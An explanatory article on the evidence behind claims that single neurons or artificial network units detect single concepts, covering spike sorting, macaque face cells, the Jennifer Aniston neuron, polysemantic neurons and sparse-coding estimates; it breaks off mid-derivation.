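# How reliable are claims that a single unit detects a single concept?

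## What it means to say that a unit detects a concept

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple parts that pass signals to one another. Neuroscientists and AI researchers sometimes report that one such part seems to stand for something they can name, such as a film actress, a cat or a curved line. "Unit" here means such a part, whether it is a brain cell, an artificial neuron or a feature that a second program has extracted from a network's activity. The reports tend to take the form "this unit detects X", which can mean several things of very different strength, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

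*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that stays recognisable across contexts, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. It adds that a network may use concepts for which people have no name. A researcher who labels a unit "cat" takes the label from human vocabulary, but the unit may actually respond to something related, such as fur or pointed ears.

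### What researchers measure

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a cell's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. To record spikes, a researcher places a fine electrode in the space between cells. In people, this is possible only when there is a medical reason for it, most often epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures begin, and some patients agree to look at pictures during their days or weeks in hospital. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe the usual session, in which a patient sees about 100 pictures six times each over half an hour.

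One wire picks up several cells at once, so researchers have to work out which cell produced each spike. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015) describe the steps in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*. A filter keeps the fast part of the signal, roughly 300 to 3,000 cycles per second. A program marks every pulse that rises above a threshold, usually three to five times the estimated background noise. It then reduces the shape of each pulse to a few numbers and groups pulses of similar shape, on the assumption that each cell's pulses have a distinct shape on a given wire. A clean group counts as a single unit. Pulses too small to tell apart go into a "multiunit" group.

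Whether a unit appears to detect a concept can depend on this sorting. In one 16-minute recording from Rey, Ison and colleagues, a wire picked up 17,439 spikes, which showed no clear response to the pictures when pooled. After sorting, a unit that had produced 4% of the spikes responded to a photograph of Vladimir Putin, and another, with 1% of them, to the Taj Mahal. Sorting can also wrongly combine spikes from different neurons. In a simulated recording in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, an operator accepted spikes from three neurons as one unit. A recorded brain unit is therefore inferred, and a unit that appears to respond to two people could be two cells.

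Artificial neurons spare researchers this trouble. In the image networks that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied in *Zoom In*, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up and replaces any negative result with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the previous layer's outputs, the w's are the weights and b is a learned constant. The result is the neuron's activation, which corresponds to a firing rate. Researchers can read it exactly, for every neuron and for as many inputs as they choose. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used 721,536 photographs in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, whereas a hospital session uses about a hundred.

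Looking for concepts in single units makes more sense in some parts of a network than in others. The step that removes negative values acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors lining meanings up with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that other parts of a language model have no such step. A single coordinate there is no more special than any weighted mixture of coordinates, so researchers look for meaningful mixtures, or "directions".

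### Five claims that share one sentence

Suppose a researcher reports a cat unit. The report could assert any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The unit responds more to cats than to other things | Average responses to cats and to a mixed set of other things, with enough repeats to rule out chance |
| Exclusiveness | It responds only to cats | A wide search for other triggers, above all near neighbours such as foxes and fur rugs |
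| Invariance | It responds to cats in every form | Cats in many poses and breeds, then drawings, then the written word |
| Uniqueness | No other unit does the same | The same tests on all the other units |
| Use | The system relies on the unit to recognise cats | Switching the unit off, or forcing it on, and checking that recognition of cats changes while other abilities do not |

Selectivity is how far a unit responds to one thing and not to others. Preference is weak selectivity, and exclusiveness is complete selectivity. Invariance is how far the unit keeps responding to the same thing when its appearance or medium changes. A unit can have either property without the other. One that responded to every picture would be perfectly invariant for cats but not selective, while one that responded only to a single photograph of one cat would be highly selective but not invariant.

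No finite test can prove that a unit responds to only one concept. The neuroscientists Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch concede this in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*. Nobody can show a patient every possible concept, so a cell that fires for one person during a session may also fire for something the patient was not shown. The evidence can be stronger in artificial networks, but it is still not conclusive. Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, and still allowed that those neurons might, in rare cases, respond to something else.

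Given time, it is easy to check whether only one unit in a network detects a concept. In a brain, more than one cell almost certainly does. The medial temporal lobe, the memory region where researchers found cells that respond to particular people, has about a billion neurons, and researchers record from only a tiny fraction of them with a few wires. If they find a cell that responds to a given actress, there must be many more. A concept activates at most about a million of these neurons, and perhaps 10 or 100 times fewer, according to an estimate in Scientific American.

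When a unit responds to a concept, readers most often assume for themselves that the system uses the unit to recognise that concept. But a unit can respond reliably to something without the system needing it for recognition. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch's best-known cell responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, yet they think the patient could have recognised her without it, and that it served to form new memories about her. They base this on another patient, H.M., who lost the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain in 1953. He still recognised people he had known before but could no longer form lasting memories.

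Only an intervention or a close study of the network's connections can show whether the network uses a unit's response to a concept. One such intervention is switching the unit off, which researchers call "ablation". In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" has a high activation whenever the word is "blue" and a near-zero activation otherwise, and changing that activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. This standard is demanding, but a neuron could meet it without being the only one that detects "blue", and without responding to a blue patch in a photograph.

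### Hits, false alarms and rare cats

Units seldom respond in an all-or-nothing way, so researchers pick a threshold and count anything above it as a response. The unit's hit rate is the share of cat images it responds to. Its false-alarm rate is the share of all other images it responds to. Its precision is the share of its responses that are to cat images.

Precision depends on something the other two do not, namely how common cats are in the test set. Take 10,000 images, of which 1% show cats, and a unit with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It responds to 90 of the 100 cat images. It also responds to 198 of the 9,900 others. Of its 288 responses, 90 are to cats, a precision of about 31%. In general, with p for the share of cats, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

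precision = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

If half of the images showed cats, the same unit's precision would be 98%. With one cat per thousand images, it would be about 4%. The unit is identical in both cases, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what was in the test set.

Gale and colleagues found this problem in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Monarch butterflies appeared in 1,241 of their photographs, about one in 580. One unit looked like a butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarchs, but those 59 were less than 5% of the monarchs in the set. At the lower threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. Gale and colleagues call this figure a false-alarm rate, but it is one minus the precision. The share of monarchs above that threshold exceeded the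 share of other images above it by 82 percentage points, so at most 18% of the other images can have crossed it. Monarchs were so rare that 18% of the other images would still far outnumber them.

Gale and colleagues think that how well a unit must perform to be called a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. One could require perfect hits and no false alarms, or only some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Whether a unit meets the looser standard can depend on how common the concept is in the images. The cat unit above meets it when half the images show cats but fails it at the same threshold when 1% do. It is safer to report the hit rate and false-alarm rate together.

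### The grandmother cell

The popular name for the idea of one cell for one familiar thing, the "grandmother cell", comes from a joke. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traces it to a course that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969. In Lettvin's story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch found some 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removed them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel, who still understood what a mother was but could no longer remember his own. Akakhievitch then moved on to grandmothers. The cells in the story have exclusiveness, invariance and use, but not uniqueness, since there are thousands of them.

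The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already made the proposal seriously in a 1967 book. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly complex patterns. Konorski supposed that this progression ends in "gnostic units" for things such as faces, hands and places. He also cited evidence that brain damage can leave a person unable to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, but still able to recognise others.

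Horace Barlow argued for a "neuron doctrine" of perception in a 1972 article, but he thought one cell was too few to capture everything in a percept. He proposed that a small group of cells represents each percept. He called them "cardinal" cells, in reference to the "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890 as the seat of consciousness, because cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous. Charles Sherrington took the opposite position to James in 1940, preferring "a million-fold democracy" of cells.

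The term "grandmother cell" never had a settled definition. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that writers left open whether such a cell responds to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it responds only to the sight of her or also to her voice and perfume. She also warns against treating grandmother cells and gnostic units as one idea, because a localised response can arise from more than one mechanism. Part of the later dispute over whether cells like the Aniston one are grandmother cells is about these definitions.

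### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The question behind the joke is how many units help represent each object, and how many objects each unit helps represent. In a local code, each object has its own unit. In a distributed code, a pattern over many units represents each object, and every unit belongs to the patterns of many objects. A sparse code lies between them, with few active units per object and few objects per unit. The example below shows six units from left to right, with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

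| Object | Local | Sparse | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 100000 | 110000 | 110100 |
| Cat | 010000 | 011000 | 011010 |
| Car | 001000 | 001100 | 001101 |
| Teacup | 000100 | 000110 | 100110 |
| Tower | 000010 | 000011 | 010011 |
| Dog | 000001 | 100001 | 101001 |

The leftmost unit in each column responds to the grandmother alone in the local code, to the grandmother and the dog in the sparse code, and to the grandmother, the teacup and the dog in the distributed code. If an experimenter shows only the grandmother, the cat, the car and the tower, the unit responds only to the grandmother under all three codes, so the experimenter cannot tell from the recording which code is in use. Removing the unit would help distinguish the local code from the other two, because the grandmother's pattern disappears under the local code, while under the others it is damaged but still differs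 from the rest.

The sparse and distributed columns look alike with so few units, but the difference grows quickly as units are added. With a hundred units and two active per object, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and each unit belongs to only 2% of them.

Sharing units between concepts reduces the number of units needed, but it can make combinations of concepts ambiguous. Under the distributed code, the grandmother and the cat together activate the first five units, and so do the teacup and the cat. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work in which small networks developed units for single letters or words when they had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when they handled one at a time. One proposed reason is that such units avoid this ambiguity. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch make a related argument for sparse codes in memory. They argue that a few cells can link a friend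 to a café by starting to fire to both, whereas linking two widely distributed patterns is slow and tends to blend them with others.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron is an artificial neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The images they generated to activate it strongly showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no shared property that would make these one concept.

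One hypothesis for why polysemantic neurons exist is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so that each neuron helps represent several features. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network that had two dimensions for five features. When the features were usually present together, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also form in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

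## Face cells in the monkey brain

Konorski proposed gnostic units without having recorded one. In the late 1960s Charles Gross and his colleagues began recording from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a region low on the side of the brain that helps the animal recognise objects. They started with bars, edges and spots of light, which Hubel and Wiesel had used successfully at earlier stages of the visual system. One cell responded to none of these but fired vigorously when a researcher waved a hand at the screen. The team spent the next twelve hours testing paper cutouts. They reported in 1972 that no simple physical property explained which cutouts made the cell respond most, but that the most effective ones looked to them most like the shadow of a monkey's hand. They also found cells that responded most strongly to faces.

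The team found the hand cell by accident, then tested only the shapes they thought to cut out. Their ranking of those shapes is good evidence that the cell responds more strongly to hand-like shapes, but not that it responds only to them.

### Patches where most cells prefer faces

Face cells became much easier to find in the 2000s, when Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues scanned macaques with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood supply. Several small areas of the inferotemporal cortex were more active when the monkeys saw faces than when they saw other objects. The team recorded from one of these "face patches" with electrodes and reported in 2006 that 97% of the visually responsive cells there preferred faces. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, reported the same preference in 94% of 286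 cells in the middle patch.

Later counts vary more. In AM, a patch further forward, *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) found that 93% of cells were face-selective. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found only 51.6% in AM and 54.5% in a middle patch, even with a lenient threshold. The second study used probes with many recording sites, which pick up whatever cells lie along them, including cells near the edge of a patch, where face cells are scarcer. This may explain part of the difference.

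"Face-selective" is also a weaker description than it sounds. A common index takes a cell's average response to faces, F, and to other objects, O, and requires

(F − O) / (F + O) > 0.33

A cell counts as a face cell if it responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, so a face cell can also respond to every object in the test set.

### One axis through a space of faces

Freiwald and Tsao reported in 2010 that some cells in AM responded to only a few individuals, whichever way the head faced. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao tested whether these cells detected particular people.

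They first turned faces into lists of numbers. They marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 photographs of faces seen from the front, and used the landmarks' positions to describe each face's shape. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks sat in the average positions, which left only differences in appearance, such as skin and hair tone. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of items varies most, they obtained 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance. Each face became a point in a 50-dimensional space, and they could also turn 50 numbers back into a realistic picture. Most dimensions affect several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

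Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 faces by drawing random points from this space. They showed each face for 150 milliseconds, three to five times, while recording from 205 face cells in two monkeys. For each cell they averaged the coordinates of all the faces, weighting each face by the number of spikes it had produced. The result is a direction that runs from the average face towards the faces that drive the cell most, and they treated it as the cell's preferred axis. Responses rose steadily along this axis from one extreme to the other, which suggests a weighted sum:

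r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + c₀

Here r is the cell's firing rate, the f's are the face's coordinates, the c's are the cell's weights and c₀ is a constant. Artificial neurons start from the same kind of sum. Geometrically, the firing rate depends only on how far along the preferred axis the face lies, which is called the face's projection onto the axis.

By contrast, a cell for one person should respond most strongly to that person's face and less as the face changes in any direction, a pattern that Chang and Tsao call an exemplar code. Changes at right angles to the preferred axis have no effect under the axis code, but under the exemplar code they weaken the response as the face moves away from the preferred one.

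A made-up example shows the difference between an axis cell and an exemplar cell. Suppose faces vary only in width and hair darkness, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An axis cell fires at 10 + 6 × width + 8 × darkness spikes per second. An exemplar cell fires at 22 spikes per second for Anna's face, and its rate falls by 6 for each unit of distance from her face, down to zero.

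| Face | Width | Hair darkness | Axis cell | Exemplar cell for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Beth | −1 | 2.25 | 22 | 0 |
| Carol | 1.4 | −0.8 | 12 | 16 |
| Dora | −1 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |

Anna has a wide face and average hair, and Beth has a narrow face and very dark hair. The axis cell responds equally to both, because Beth's narrower face takes away 18 spikes and her darker hair adds 18. Carol looks much more like Anna than Beth does, yet the cell fires about half as much for Carol as for Anna. An experimenter who showed only Anna, Carol and Dora, and counted anything above 20 spikes as a response, would wrongly report that the cell detects Anna. The risk of this mistake is greater with 50 dimensions, because a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting the cell.

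Chang and Tsao worked out each face cell's preferred axis during the recording, then showed the monkey 144 new faces that varied both along that axis and at right angles to it. Across 22 cells, responses varied only 8.5% as much at right angles to the axis as along it. The cells that had seemed to prefer a few individuals followed the same pattern. Their firing stayed low along most of the axis and rose steeply near one end, so few faces in any set drove them strongly. Those faces often did not look obviously alike, because the cells barely responded to differences at right angles to the axis.

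The axis code predicts responses fairly well. On 100 faces that Chang and Tsao had kept out of the fitting, it explained 57% of the variance in 32 cells' responses, against 42% for the exemplar code. No model could have explained more than about 71%, because a cell's response to the same face varies from one showing to the next. Chang and Tsao could also use the responses of all 205 cells to pick the face a monkey had seen out of 40 candidates about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing. But how well the model predicts depends on the dimensions used to describe faces. When Chang and Tsao took 50 dimensions directly from the pixels, without separating shape from appearance, the same kind of model explained only 30% of the variance. Researchers have since used face spaces to study human cells too. Cao (2025), for example, used one derived from a face-recognition network.

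### Axes that people can name

Even if a cell responds to a position along an axis, the axis might still correspond to something people have a word for. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for such axes in recordings of 159 AM cells from two monkeys viewing 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. The training uses no labels for what the numbers should mean, but a penalty, whose strength is set by the parameter β, pushes them to vary independently.

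The trained network used 11 units. When Higgins and colleagues varied one unit at a time, they saw the rebuilt faces change in hairstyle, age, face shape or smile. They then measured how much each brain cell's response depended on a single unit rather than on several. By this measure, the β-VAE matched the cells better than all the other models they tried, including a version of Chang and Tsao's 50-dimensional space. One cell's firing followed the unit for gender, and another's followed the unit for smiling.

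Higgins and colleagues tested whether this match depended on the individual cells or only on the population as a whole. They replaced the 159 cells with 159 random weighted mixtures of them and repeated the comparison. The match dropped almost to the level of a random baseline, which is good evidence that the individual cells line up with the network's factors better than arbitrary combinations do. The same kind of control is useful for artificial neurons.

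The labels given to the units are less certain than the match between units and cells. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to label each unit from 17 options. On average, 32% agreed on a label, compared with about 12% expected by chance, and agreement ranged from 11% for the least clear unit to 70.5% for the clearest. Close matches were also a minority, since a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the older face space together in only about 10% of the cells. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their few factors cannot fully describe faces, and attribute this partly to the small set of training pictures. Even a perfect "smile" cell would respond to smiles on many different people.

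### Searches that go beyond photographs of faces

The studies described so far chose cells that preferred faces and then tested them mostly with faces. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used the cells' firing to guide the choice of images. A generative network turned lists of numbers into pictures, which the researchers showed to an awake macaque while recording from its visual cortex. A genetic algorithm combined and slightly altered the lists whose pictures had produced the most spikes to make the next batch. Over many rounds, the pictures came to produce more firing than large numbers of natural photographs did. Researchers optimise images for artificial neurons in a similar way.

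Some of the evolved pictures resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, and others matched no category that a person would name. The more closely a new picture resembled a cell's evolved image, the more strongly the cell responded to it, so the evolved images were not just oddities of the method. This kind of search can miss images that the generator cannot produce, but it does not require the experimenter to guess the concept in advance.

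*Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* tested whether images evolved to drive face cells look like faces to people. Participants rated these images as only slightly more face-like than images evolved to drive other cells, and always as distinct from real faces. Among natural photographs, the ones people found more face-like tended to drive the face cells more. This relationship disappeared among the evolved images, which drove the cells strongly but got low ratings. An experimenter who used only photographs would have concluded that the cells respond to how much a picture looks like a face.

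In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, cells in two monkeys' face patches also responded strongly to parts of real scenes where a body implied that a face should be, even when something else was there. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared ten pictures of illusory faces, which are objects in which people sometimes see faces, with ten ordinary object pictures. People had rated the two sets as equally face-like, at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Face cells still responded somewhat more to the illusory faces, so their responses depended on something besides how face-like the pictures seemed to people.

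Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, tested whether a cell's preference for faces is separate from its responses to other objects. They recorded how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's pattern of responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not account for this link, but the features of artificial neural networks trained to classify objects in general did. On this view, a face cell responds to certain visual features wherever they occur, and faces have many of them.

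### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

If Vinken and colleagues' account is complete, a cell should have the same preferred axis for faces as for everything else. Shi and colleagues tested this in three macaques, using a common set of 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects in their main analyses. They described each picture by 60 numbers from a late layer of AlexNet, then computed one axis for each cell from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of this 60-dimensional space where faces lie, as expected of cells that detect faces. The face axes of the same cells pointed in many directions and could not predict the cells' responses to objects.

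Timing explained the mismatch. When Shi and colleagues recomputed the axes in 20-millisecond windows, a cell's face axis agreed with its object axis between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch, the face axis then reversed direction in the two main dimensions of the space, while the object axis stayed the same. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. Shi and colleagues interpret the early response as detecting a face and the later one as distinguishing between faces.

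The two stages differ enough that a program trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the late ones. The early responses identified faces better when only a few cells were used, and the late responses did better with more cells. These findings support Vinken and colleagues' view for the first 100 milliseconds and the idea of a face-specific code after that. A single label for a cell, whether "face" or "round chin", can therefore be right for one part of its response and wrong for another. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University who did not take part in the study, draws a similar conclusion in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* and favors giving up strict definitions of what a neuron responds to.

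A cell's firing strength was a poor sign that it was processing a face. Pictures of animal bodies without faces made the cells fire more strongly on average than some faces did, but did not trigger the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces triggered it despite producing weak responses. Hit and false-alarm rates calculated from spike counts over the whole response would not show this difference.

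### Faces the monkey knows

Chang and Tsao concluded that the face patches contain no detectors for individual people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, objects that their 2,000 test faces were computer-generated humans whom the monkeys had never met. Grandmother cells are supposed to represent familiar things, so no version of the theory predicts that a monkey has a cell for a human stranger. Bowers also rejects the argument that a brain has too few cells to give one to each of billions of possible faces, since it would need cells only for the faces it knows. In the version of the theory he defends, a cell may respond weakly to similar faces, and the animal recognises the individual when the cell's firing passes a threshold.

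In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) call the idea of one neuron for one face a straw man, because researchers had long thought that populations of cells represent individual faces. If they are right, Chang and Tsao's evidence against single-person cells refuted an idea few people believed, but their account of what the cells do instead was still new.

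One of Chang and Tsao's own controls gives Bowers's objection some support. They trained an artificial network to recognise 500 people, with one unit in the final layer for each person. The network identified each face as the person whose unit had the highest activation. When they showed it their 2,000 generated faces, the axis code explained 80% of the variance in these units' activations and the exemplar code explained 67.5%. Units that each served to identify one person therefore looked like axis units in this test. A cell could likewise respond along an axis to strangers' faces and still serve to identify one familiar person. The monkey recordings don't show that any cell serves this purpose, and Chang and Tsao think the brain identifies individuals at a later stage, from the measurements that the face patches provide.

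Liang She and colleagues later tested familiar faces. They showed monkeys pictures and videos every day for at least a month to build a set of 36 familiar monkey faces, then mixed these with 1,000 unfamiliar ones. In AM, a cell's preferred axis was at first similar for both groups. After about 105 milliseconds, the axis for familiar faces moved away from the axis for unfamiliar ones. The same happened somewhat later in a patch of the perirhinal cortex, an area involved in visual memory. A general rise or fall in firing could not explain the change, because familiar faces in the middle of a cell's original axis often produced its strongest response.

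Bowers was therefore right that results from unfamiliar faces do not simply carry over to familiar ones. But She and colleagues still interpret the change as a new axis rather than as cells for individuals, because an axis fitted to the 36 familiar faces predicted responses to them as well as an axis fitted to 36 unfamiliar faces predicted responses to those. This comparison is much weaker than the test with engineered faces. They described each face by 20 features for the comparison, and with only 36 faces it is hard to tell a cell that follows an axis from one that prefers a particular monkey. Bowers points out that Quian Quiroga and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately showed human patients people and places they already knew well.

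## The Jennifer Aniston neuron and how many concepts such a cell covers

Bowers contrasts the monkey work with the experiment that made single-concept cells famous. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported it in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They recorded from eight epilepsy patients aged 17 to 47. In earlier recordings they had noticed a unit that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and others that responded only to the Beatles, Michael Jordan or *The Simpsons*. They designed the new experiment to search for such units systematically.

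### Two sessions with each patient

In a screening session, the researchers showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some they had chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in random order, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it showed a human face. The researchers then worked out which pictures had made at least one unit respond.

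For the testing session, the researchers collected three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, with as much variety in clothing, size and viewpoint as possible. They held this session soon after the first because recording conditions can change within hours and they wanted to record the same units. Testing sessions used an average of about 89 pictures. Most showed one of about 14 people or things, and the rest were single pictures of other items.

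The test for a response used a unit's median spike count over the six showings of a picture, counted between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A unit had responded if this median was at least two spikes and at least five standard deviations above the unit's average count before pictures appeared. The threshold is high because each unit has about 90 chances per session to cross a lower one by luck.

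The testing sessions yielded 993 units, of which 343 were single units and 650 were multiunits. Across both types, 132 units responded to at least one picture. A responsive unit responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average.

The researchers also tested whether a unit responded to a person or only to a particular photograph. For a session with seven pictures of one actress, they gradually lowered the response threshold and recorded, at each level, the share of her pictures that reached it (the hit rate) and the share of all other pictures that did (the false-alarm rate). The area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate equals the chance that a random picture of the actress produces more spikes than a random other picture, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They then computed the same area for 99 groups of seven pictures drawn at random from the session. They classed the unit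 as invariant only if the actress's area was larger than all 99.

Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed. Thirty-eight responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to a kind of animal and two to a food. The random groups are a useful baseline for chance, but the comparison slightly favors the real group because it always includes a picture already known to drive the unit. If that picture outranked all others and the other six were ranked at random, the area would average about 0.57. The 51 units had areas between 0.76 and 1.00, with a median of 0.94, so this advantage explains little of the result.

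### The Aniston and Berry cells

The best-known unit was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston alone, with about five spikes each time, and its area under the ROC curve was 1.00. Before pictures appeared, it fired only one spike per 50 showings. It responded at most very weakly to other faces, famous or not, and to buildings, animals and objects. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted among the other pictures. The perfect score is therefore for detecting pictures of Aniston by herself, which is narrower than detecting Jennifer Aniston in any picture.

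A unit in another patient's right hippocampus passed harder tests. It responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, but not to other drawings or to Catwoman pictures that did not show her. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry", which look nothing like her face. The researchers showed written names in 18 of the 21 testing sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person or thing and to its name but to no other name.

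One multiunit responded to the Sydney Opera House, its written name and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the researchers treated the two buildings as one landmark. This is reasonable if the unit responds to what the patient recognises, but the score then depends on that assumption.

Quian Quiroga and others added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). They presented each person or thing in three pictures, as a written name and as a name spoken by a computer-generated voice. A hippocampal cell responded to Oprah Winfrey in all these forms, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. A cell in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, responded to Saddam Hussein in all the forms and to nothing else in the session. Some cells responded to the researchers themselves, whom the patients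 had met only a day or two before, so a cell can acquire such a response quickly.

Such a cell does not always respond the same way to a person's pictures and name, though. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) found that a cell's responses seldom differed between pictures of the same person, but differed more often between pictures and names.

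### What silence to a hundred pictures rules out

These experiments give good evidence of invariance but much weaker evidence that a cell responds to only one concept. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. Rey and colleagues mention cells that responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, or to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam* reports that in the 2009 study, one cell responded to snakes and spiders, and another to four buildings, including the White House and the World Trade Center.

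These cells were easy to find, which is a reason to think that the others also respond to more than one thing. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different things. If each cell responded to only one of 20,000, the chance that a set of 94 pictures included a given cell's one thing would be less than 0.5%, and about five of the 993 units would respond. The researchers found 132, about as many as one would expect if each cell responded to roughly 30 things. The argument assumes that cells are spread evenly over everything a person knows. If many more cells are devoted to film stars and relatives than to teaspoons, researchers who mostly used pictures of such people would find single-concept cells more often.

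A simple calculation shows how little a cell's silence proves. Suppose a cell responds to a fraction a of all the things a patient knows. The chance that it stays silent for n things picked at random is

(1 − a)ⁿ

For a = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A cell that responds to 3% of everything has about a one-in-twenty chance of responding to none of the hundred pictures. If a cell responds to none of them, only rates above about 3% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3/n for any large n. A cell that responds to 3% of 20,000 things responds to 600 of them.

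Here n is the number of different things shown, so seven pictures of one person count once. The screening session used about 94 mostly unrelated pictures, so it is better evidence of exclusiveness than the testing session, which is better evidence of invariance. Lowering the limit to one thing in a thousand would take about 3,000 pictures of different things, or 15 hours at the usual pace of a hundred per half hour.

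### An estimate from many cells at once

Three per cent is only an upper limit for one cell. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues combined the responses of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients to estimate the most likely value of *a*, again defined as the share of known things to which a cell responds. To simplify the estimate, they assumed that a cell either responds to a picture or does not, that responses to different pictures and of different cells are independent, and that every cell has the same *a*.

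Before seeing any data, they treated every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. The last two factors are the chance of s responses and S − s silences, and the others make the total probability 1. For a cell that is silent for all 100 pictures, the average of this distribution is about 1%, and 95% of it lies below 2.9%, close to the limit from the rule of three. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the average is about 2%.

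Many cells recorded together give a sharper estimate. If dozens of cells ignore the same pictures, a is probably much smaller than any one of those cells would suggest. Waydo and colleagues therefore worked out how likely a session with N cells and S pictures is, for each value of a, to produce exactly Nᵣ responding cells and Sᵣ pictures that make some cell respond. Because they had started with all values equally likely, the density for a after the session is proportional to that probability:

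f(a | Nᵣ, Sᵣ) ∝ P(Nᵣ, Sᵣ | a)

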